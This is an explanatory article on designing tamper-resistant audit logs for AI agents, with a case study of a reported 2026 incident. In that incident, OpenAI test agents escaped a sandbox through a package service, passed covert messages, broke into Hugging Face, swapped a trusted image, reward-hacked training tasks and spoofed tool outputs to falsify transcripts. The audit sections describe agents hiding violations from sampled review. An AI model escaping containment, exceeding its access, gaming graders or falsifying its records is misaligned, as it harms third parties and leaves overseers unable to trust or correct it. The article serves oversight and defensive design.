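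A log should also show on whose behalf an agent acted. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably let people trace each important action to a person, limit it to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

### Five steps to a safer log

To delete a file, a language model has to request a tool, and an ordinary program around the model, often called the harness, carries out the request. The harness should therefore write the log, recording each request before running it and the result afterwards. The model then can't keep an action out of the log by failing to mention it. If the entry is sent to another machine before the request runs, it will survive even if the action wipes the disk. If the harness can't record a request, it should refuse to run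 it. The harness also needs to run under a different account from the tools, because a tool with the same permissions could alter the harness.

The second step is to send each entry to a separate machine immediately. An intruder who takes over the agent's machine at 3 p.m. can falsify later entries, but can't use that machine to alter or delete what the log store received earlier. Many logging programs send entries in batches to reduce traffic. With one batch a minute, the intruder could still delete up to a minute of entries, perhaps including those that record the break-in. To prevent this, the harness should wait for the store to confirm each entry before running the action that the entry records. A data diode can't carry that confirmation back, so a developer who uses one has to rely on numbered entries to detect losses.

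Third, the harness's account on the store should only be able to add entries, so that someone who steals its password can't change or delete old ones. The account shouldn't be able to read the log either, because the log may contain other people's data, and Pirch and colleagues extracted other users' sessions from all four agents. An agent that needs to remember its earlier work can keep separate notes. Someone with the stolen password could still add false entries, so the store should record its own timestamp and the sender's identity with each one. This prevents back-dating and makes it harder to pose as another agent.

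Fourth, the store should link its entries with hashes and regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, a step called anchoring. If the store's administrators later alter, delete or insert older entries, the log will no longer match the anchored hash. Anchoring does not protect entries added after the last anchor.

Finally, a team that doesn't run the agent should administer the store. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives the example of a company whose agent checks purchase orders against invoices. The internal audit team repeats the checks with a second agent, which is built on the same family of models and reads the same logs. The paper gives this audit the lowest grade, the same as if the first agent had audited itself, partly because an operator with access to the host machine can rewrite the logs. The top grade requires putting a different party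 in charge, whatever technology is used.

Much of this design is older than AI agents. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers the protection of logs in control AU-9, whose numbered enhancements are optional additions to the basic control:

| Step | Tampering it counters | Closest part of AU-9 |
|---|---|---|
| The harness records each event before the action | keeping an event out of the record | none |
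| Entries go to a separate system at once | alteration and deletion from the agent's machine | AU-9(2): storage on a physically separate system |
| The agent's side can only add entries | alteration and deletion through its account | basic control: no unauthorised access, modification or deletion |
| Hashes, anchored outside | later alteration, deletion or insertion by the store's administrators | AU-9(3): cryptographic protection |
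| A different team runs the store | all four forms, when the agent's operators attempt them on the store | AU-9(4): only selected privileged users manage logging |

AU-9 protects records that already exist, so it doesn't cover the first step. NIST covers the creation of records in AU-12 and logging failures in AU-5, which includes an option to shut the system down when they occur. AU-9 is also looser than the design above. Each organisation decides how often to copy records to the separate system, so a weekly copy could comply, and AU-9 doesn't require an anchor with an outside party. NIST's standard baselines for US federal systems include separate storage and cryptographic protection only for systems in the highest impact category.

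### What three proposals measured

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent logs. Sharif submitted it in March to the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, and revised it in August. It is an individual draft, which anyone may submit, not an IETF standard. It expires in February 2027 unless he updates it.

The first version of Sharif's draft didn't specify when to write an entry. He now requires one in advance whenever an agent's decision ends in a refusal or a referral to a human, because an entry written afterwards can't prove that a check came first. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, he also requires an advance entry before any action that changes something outside the agent. But agents at the two lowest of his five trust levels may write their own logs. At higher levels, the draft recommends but doesn't strictly require a separate recorder.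 *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, builds in this separation. The platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge them without the platform's key.

The other two proposals come with working software. Agent Flight Recorder intercepts tool calls, links their log entries in a hash chain and groups them into Merkle trees of, for example, 100 events. It records a hash for each tree on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. PunkGo is a program for people who run agents on their own computers, where no company keeps the log. It checks whether an agent may take an action and stores the log entries in a Merkle tree.

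| | Agent Audit Trail | Agent Flight Recorder | PunkGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median delay per event | not measured | 0.048 ms (plain logging: 0.020 ms) | 0.7 ms for reading, 1.3 ms for other actions |
| Storage per event | not measured; recommended limit of 64 KB | 512 bytes (plain logging: 272) | not reported |
| Outside anchor | optional | yes | not yet |
| Main attacker considered | someone who changes or inserts records | someone who takes over the agent's machine | an agent without administrator rights |

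The delays aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different computers and workloads, but both are far shorter than the seconds a model may take to choose an action. Over 10,000 actions in a day, PunkGo would delay an agent by about 13 seconds and Agent Flight Recorder by about half a second. Agent Flight Recorder's entries for that day would take up about 5 MB. However, both teams measured recording on the local machine. Waiting for a separate store to confirm each entry would add a network round trip, from about a millisecond within a data centre to perhaps a tenth of a second across an ocean.

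Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last event because no later entry contained that event's hash. The Merkle trees caught those changes too, but only because the last event completed a group of 100. They would not have protected an event in an unfinished group. Only the blockchain anchor revealed a second version of the log with a different history.

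Anchoring 100,000 events in groups of 100 would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum, but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it, at the fees the researchers assumed. Smaller groups leave an intruder less time to rewrite recent entries. At one event per second, groups of 10 would cut that time from 100 seconds to 10 and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is worth using only between parties who haven't agreed on anyone to trust. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

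Zhang tested PunkGo by editing a stored event directly in its database, and the next check failed, as it should. But Zhang states that PunkGo doesn't yet defend against someone with administrator rights who stops the program, edits the database and rebuilds the whole tree. PunkGo also slows down as the log grows. Producing a proof took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries, and a test with 100,000 was too slow to be practical.

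### Who deleted the file?

Suppose a researcher named Ana asks an agent to free up disk space on a server, and it deletes results.csv, the only copy of a month's measurements. A log that follows the five steps might contain these entries:

| Entry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 14:02:01 | Ana's instruction: "Free up disk space" |
| 42 | 14:02:07 | The agent's request to delete results.csv, with a hash of the file |
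| 43 | 14:02:07 | The harness's decision: the rules allow deletion in this folder, so no human approval needed |
| 44 | 14:02:08 | The result: file deleted, no errors |

The first three entries reach the separate store before the deletion runs. If the agent then tells Ana that the file was already missing, an investigator can disprove this, because the harness could only have computed the hash in entry 42 from an existing file. If Ana finds an old copy on a laptop, she can use the same hash to check whether it is identical to the deleted file.

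The entries don't show why the agent chose that file. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log because its form differs between models, it may contain private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid recording it. The agent could also hide the deletion in a script with a harmless name. As Jing learned from the swapped file, the harness has to record the script's contents as well as the command that starts it.

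Each of the three proposals would leave different evidence. Agent Audit Trail would record the tool's name and a hash of its parameters. An investigator who already suspected that the agent had deleted results.csv could hash the parameters for that deletion and look for a match, but couldn't read the file's name in the log. Agent Flight Recorder would record the command that ran if the agent used a tool that the recorder intercepts. With PunkGo, the agent carries out the action itself and then submits a report. PunkGo checks only the report's format, so a dishonest agent could delete the file and report that it had done something else.

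Suppose the company running the agent is dishonest and wants to blame Ana, so an administrator changes entry 43 to show that she approved the deletion. If an outside party already holds an anchor that covers the entry, the company can't produce a valid proof for the new version, which proves tampering. If the administrator makes the change before the entry is anchored, the anchor will cover the false version as if it were genuine. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that approvals carry the approver's digital signature, in which case the administrator would also need Ana's private key to forge her approval.

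The company could hide a deletion more effectively by excluding deletions from the log in advance. Entry 41 would then be followed by the next recorded event, with no gap in the numbering, and every hash would match. An investigator would need outside evidence, such as a backup service's records showing that the file existed at 14:00 and was gone by 15:00. Those records would prove that the log was incomplete, but not who deleted the file.

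### Random audits when an agent can hide evidence

Reviewers can't check 10,000 entries a day for every agent, so they have to pick a sample. In *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) model random audits of an agent that can hide evidence. More frequent audits deter some violations but lead the agent to hide the remaining ones better.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a detected violation costs the agent 100 points, and breaking a rule gains it between 0 and 50 points, with every value equally likely. An audit always detects an open violation. For 10 points, the agent can hide the evidence, and an audit then detects the violation only 25% of the time. If reviewers audit 10% of actions, an open violation costs the agent on average

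0.10 × 100 = 10 points,

while a hidden one costs

10 + 0.10 × 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points.

So hiding a violation isn't worthwhile, and the agent openly breaks the rule whenever it would gain more than 10 points, which is 80% of the time. If reviewers audit half of all actions, the agent loses 50 points for an open violation and 22.5 for a hidden one. It then breaks the rule 55% of the time and hides every violation.

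| Actions audited | Chance that an audit detects a hidden violation | Actions that break the rule | Audits that find a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 55% | 14% |
| 100% | 25% | 30% | 8% |
| 50% | 75% | 5% | 4% |

In this example, raising the audit rate from 10% to 50% lowers the share of audits that find a violation from 80% to 14%. Reviewers might think they had nearly solved the problem, but the agent would still be breaking the rule more than half the time. Making evidence harder to hide (the last row) works better here than auditing everything, which is an argument for moving the log out of the agent's reach.

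*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) describes a similar effect in training. In its model, an agent penalised for detected cheating can switch from open to hidden cheating on tasks it isn't confident it can solve, unless the monitor rarely misses hidden cheating. The monitor may then flag fewer cases, and the developer may believe the penalty worked. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) adds that a more credible check on records gives agents a stronger incentive to tamper with any records they can reach.

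*Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind Gans and Holden's result. One is that the agent doesn't know in advance which actions reviewers will audit. Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent that knew which 20% of its tasks would be audited. It attempted a violation in 79.2% of tasks, and the audits found none. Reviewers can avoid this problem by choosing which log entries to audit only after the agent has acted, provided the entries still contain enough evidence.

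The other assumption is that the agent weighs gains against penalties, as a rational criminal might. Current AI models don't always do this. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models could cheat to pass tests of their code. Threatening a review deterred only one of the models in the planned comparison, whereas a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. A model based on this assumption is therefore a better guide to what a more calculating agent might do than to how today's systems behave.

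The agents in those experiments couldn't alter their logs, but they still concealed what their code did. They described code that broke the rules as compliant in 22% of reports and disguised a special case as a general rule in 33% of solutions. Reviewers therefore have to compare an agent's reports with its code and the recorded tool calls.

### Storage costs and private data

The bytes and milliseconds in the table above leave out most of the cost. An agent that controls a computer by looking at its screen might take 10,000 screenshots a day. At 1 MB each, that is 10 GB a day, or about 11 TB of write-once storage over three years. A company could keep only hashes of the screenshots, but then an investigator couldn't see what the agent saw. A separate team to run the store costs still more, and a firm with five employees can't set one up. It could pay an outside provider to keep the log,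 which would also put the log under a different party's control.

A complete log of an agent's work may contain passwords, private emails and customer records, so the log store is itself a target. Sharif's format requires the log to hold hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the raw data. If a person asks for their data to be erased, the company replaces the entry with a marker giving the reason for deletion and the original's hash. Checking software then accepts the break in the chain. As with the erasure methods described earlier, a dishonest operator could hide an entry by inventing an erasure request.

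Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the others. The software derives these keys from a shared key for each group of events. Deleting one event's key therefore does not make the event unreadable, because anyone with the group key can compute the deleted key again. To erase an event, the company has to save the keys of any other events in the group that it wants to keep readable, then destroy the group key.

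### Actions that never reach the log

A harness can record only what passes through it. Pirch and colleagues had this problem when they built a monitor for their own tests. The monitor followed one running program, so it could miss other programs that the agent started and software that a separate service launched for the agent. They had to add rules for both. An agent that schedules a script to run at midnight creates the same problem, because the script may do its work long after the harness has recorded a successful request.

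Some systems leave events out by design. PunkGo records nothing when it refuses an action because the agent lacks permission. In one of Zhang's tests, 5 of 20 actions were outside the agent's permissions, and none of these produced an entry. In the published sequence of steps, PunkGo checks permissions before it deducts anything from the agent's budget of actions. This seems to contradict Zhang's argument that attempts use up the budget, which limits how often an agent can probe for weaknesses. Developers can and probably should add entries for refusals, because an investigator would want to know if an agent had repeatedly tried to delete a protected backup.

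An auditor can estimate how complete a log is by having the agent carry out harmless test actions and checking that each one appears. If the log randomly omitted 1% of actions, the chance that 300 test actions would all appear is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

So 300 successes would be good evidence that random faults affect fewer than 1% of actions. They would be weak evidence against deliberate omissions, because an operator who recognised the tests could record those actions and leave out others.

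The operator also decides which tools pass through the recorder, how much detail each entry contains and when to update the harness. Signatures and anchors don't restrict any of these choices. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the part that handles tool calls in protected hardware with remote attestation, so that an outsider could check that this part is the published version. They haven't built this, and the outsider would still have to confirm that the agent had no other way to act. Customers can keep their own records of what an agent does on their systems and compare them with the operator's log. This works for a payment or an email, which leaves a trace with someone else, but not for a file that the agent deletes on the operator's server.

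## OpenAI, 2026: an isolated test environment and its package service

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through the internal service that supplied the environment with software. Some also tried to falsify the records of their actions. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and Hugging Face published its own account, based on different logs.

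### A supply route that agents could write to

The test was called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent tries to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret value that proves it succeeded. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a product that downloads software packages from the internet and stores them for internal use. The sandboxes could connect to Artifactory, which could connect to the internet.

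OpenAI intended Artifactory, the package service, only to bring packages into the test environment. But the shared credentials it gave the agents also let them write files, so one agent could leave a file for another to find. The first message came from an agent in a training run that needed a protein database it couldn't reach: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Two weeks later, agents got around the isolation by using a flaw in Artifactory to make it contact outside websites for them.

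| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to Artifactory, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to ExploitGym, but the run continues |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes Artifactory offline after an outage |
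| 6 July | A rebuilt Artifactory comes online |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion |

The alert on 27 June gave OpenAI a good chance to stop this. Responders worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines, but the staff on call advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. In late May, another team had seen an agent using the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't understand that the board existed or why it mattered.

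When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, it removed the shared credentials from new workloads, blocked the known flaws and wiped the old messages. Within two days, agents found that they could still create folders in Artifactory's cache, its store of downloaded files, and wrote messages in the folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this second message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

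A shared cache is hard to make one-way because reading from it also changes it. When one agent requests a package, the cache stores a copy, and other agents can see that it is there. Some agents sent messages by requesting pages with invented names, which Artifactory then stored. Taking away their permission to write files would therefore not have been enough to stop them. A fixed set of approved packages, or a separate cache for each agent, would have closed this particular channel.

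Agents also found several flaws in Artifactory that its maker, JFrog, didn't know about. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the release notes for the repaired version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. An organisation that had installed every available update would still have been exposed to these flaws in July.

The agents got into Hugging Face using login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online and flaws in how the company processed uploaded datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many agents could already calculate the secret values, but expected the scorer to check their transcripts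 and reject any value they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

### Whether agents altered trusted software

From 9 July, an agent used one of the unknown flaws to replace a container image, a ready-to-run packaged copy of software. Artifactory fetched an image that the agent controlled and stored it under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image by name could then have received the agent's version. OpenAI confirmed the swap but found no evidence that any machine had downloaded or run the false image. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents build easier versions of many test programs and apparently load them into the cache, but never saw Artifactory deliver one in place of the original.

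This is reasonable evidence that the swap did no harm, though Artifactory's records may not be conclusive because agents had administrator access to it for part of the period. A stronger safeguard would have been for the test machines to request the image by its hash instead of its name. They would then have rejected the replacement, just as a downloader can reject a changed picture from LAION's index.

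According to OpenAI's timeline, on 19 July an agent altered part of a running test by replacing the programs that handled connections to its target with programs of its own, and half an hour later an agent captured the secret value. A score from a run like this is weak evidence of whether the model can do the task as set.

A company that hosts datasets for other developers could also pass tampering on to them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and the company checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. But one agent changed a private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion in Hugging Face's software. Nobody merged it, but the proposal triggered an automatic process that ran the agent's code. Requiring a second person to approve each change offers little protection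 if the change runs before anyone has read it.

### What training rewarded

OpenAI does not report that agents altered any stored training files. But training data also includes the scores used in reinforcement learning, and some of those scores rewarded rule-breaking. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to re-create a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to write files into the environment that held the original, copied the code and submitted it. It received a high reward, which made the model more likely to break rules in similar ways again.

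The scoring program may have worked as designed, and every hash of the program and the task could have matched. The program still gave the wrong score because the agent had interfered with the environment around the task. Everitt and colleagues warned about this kind of tampering in 2019.

OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model that led the attack and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but the serious ones, such as those that shared data, increased sharply. Wiping Artifactory in July could not undo these changes. The agents that started the second message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use, and OpenAI thinks the training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them. On 25 July it stopped training and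 using that model and the models derived from it.

These findings about training come only from OpenAI, since its agreement with the outside investigators didn't cover how the behaviour arose. But OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate them, because they suggest that its training contributed to the attack.

### Attempts to falsify the records

OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs or message logs, mainly to hide cheating from automated graders. It says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues only partly agreed, because about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them contained falsified tool calls. They spent six days at OpenAI without payment. The company agreed to or set their questions and dates, and had the right to redact their report.

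All the falsified entries found were small tests. Agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands, which let them appear to run one command while running another. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that prints the word "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agents' preparations were still visible in the transcripts, as was reasoning in which they openly discussed the trick.

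OpenAI and the investigators published on the same day, and neither report explains why their findings differ. Both could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI didn't count tests that fooled nobody. Either way, the method worked on the transcripts the investigators received.

Append-only storage would merely have preserved the false entries, just as it would have preserved Stuxnet's replayed sensor readings. A harness outside the sandbox can accurately record which commands an agent requested, but it may receive false results if the agent controls the program that runs them.

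Changing old entries was harder. Many agents had already seen a secret value they weren't supposed to have, and some looked for ways to remove it from their transcripts. They could edit log files inside their containers, but the real transcripts were stored elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful edits to old entries but couldn't rule them out, and they had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. That day, agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

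Some records disappeared without tampering. When a container reset, its transcript went back to an earlier state and lost the most recent entries. Some agents tried to cause resets to erase entries in this way. The investigators saw no attempt succeed up to 13 July, but other resets left small gaps in many transcripts. A log that immediately sent each entry to separate storage would have kept the missing entries.

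The message board survived these resets, so the investigators could use it to check the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. There were more than a thousand transcripts, too many and too long for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They acknowledge that it made mistakes, missed some known falsifications and could have deliberately misled them, though they noticed no case of this.

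An AI attacker can also fabricate large amounts of evidence "without meaning to", a co-author of another post-mortem writes on a page from SANS, a security training organisation. The page's advice is to rebuild systems from known-good copies rather than rely on a reconstruction of the attack to find everything that needs repair.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions

Hugging Face investigated without access to OpenAI's transcripts, and at first without knowing that OpenAI was involved. The agents had taken over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that sandbox while shutting them out. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) explains how its investigators built a timeline by matching the logged actions to commands and then comparing them with records from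 Hugging Face's own servers. The timeline contains about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 groups.

Hugging Face had too many logs to sort by hand, and the agents had split up and encrypted much of their code. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

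The two sets of logs were useful together because they were in different places. The agents had full control of the Modal sandbox and could have deleted or changed anything there. A command that also left a trace on Hugging Face's servers is much harder to dispute. Separate logs can also fill each other's gaps. Suppose each of two logs misses 10% of events at random. The share missing from both is

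0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

Out of 20,000 actions, one log would be missing about 2,000, while the two together would be missing about 200. The benefit shrinks if the same person can delete entries from both. In this case, agents also had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, so any logs stored only there would have been at risk. Hugging Face claims to have reconstructed only the actions it could recover, and nobody knows how many others there were.

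Comparing records also showed that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in somebody else's online account. It contacted Hugging Face the next day and learned that the company had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. Before that contact, OpenAI had not connected its alert with the attack that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

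A third set of evidence was public the whole time. The agents had stored pieces of their programs in almost a million links made with a public link-shortening service. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how outside researchers followed the links in September and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found, but it hadn't known about this list of links. The researchers also found that agents had tried to delete traces of their work, but the links had stayed online for more than two months on a service that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face ran.

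### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced many changes in its technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some were in place by the end of August, and others were still under way.

| Change | Barrier it strengthens |
|---|---|
| Remove the shared credentials, and then Artifactory itself, from the research environment for agents | limits on who can write |
| Run untrusted code only in virtual machines, which separate it more firmly from the host computer | limits on who can write |
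| Stop workloads from changing their own network restrictions | limits on who can write, applied to the barrier itself |
| Block high-risk tests from the internet, including indirect routes, with two independent layers of control | one-way data paths, though in software |
| Record network and administrator activity consistently, with more sensors on the machines | logs, by recording more |
| Have AI monitors read the reasoning and actions of capable models during training and tests | logs, by checking them sooner |
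| Reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | none of the three; it corrects the scores used in training |
| Set clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run | none of the three; it makes detection more useful |

The log changes increase how much is collected and read, but neither document mentions append-only storage or a copy of the logs held by an outside party. This omission is surprising after an incident in which agents researched how to rewrite their transcripts and gained control of a research cluster. Under the network changes, some research workloads may still fetch live web pages through an internal service if OpenAI approves the case.

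OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with the incident in mind, so a new kind of attack might be harder to catch. Someone also has to act on an alert, as the events of 27 June showed. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule might have prevented more harm in June than better detection would have.

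In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring.

### How unusual the conditions were

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. Its models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

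The evidence supports OpenAI's explanation of what drove the agents, but not its claim that the circumstances were rare. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way. The agents that misused Artifactory in early May were doing unrelated training tasks, which were also impossible because the agents couldn't reach the files they needed. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

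The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and study their training data. Wijk and colleagues could neither run the main model nor study its training data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

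Other critics focus on OpenAI's conduct. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why the US authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the federal law against computer fraud. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control in 1988 and led to its author's conviction. Proving that OpenAI intended the intrusion would be difficult, since the company didn't know about the intrusion until a week after it had ended. The decision to let the run continue after the June alert is easier to criticise, because responders knew by then that agents were using the package service to reach other machines.
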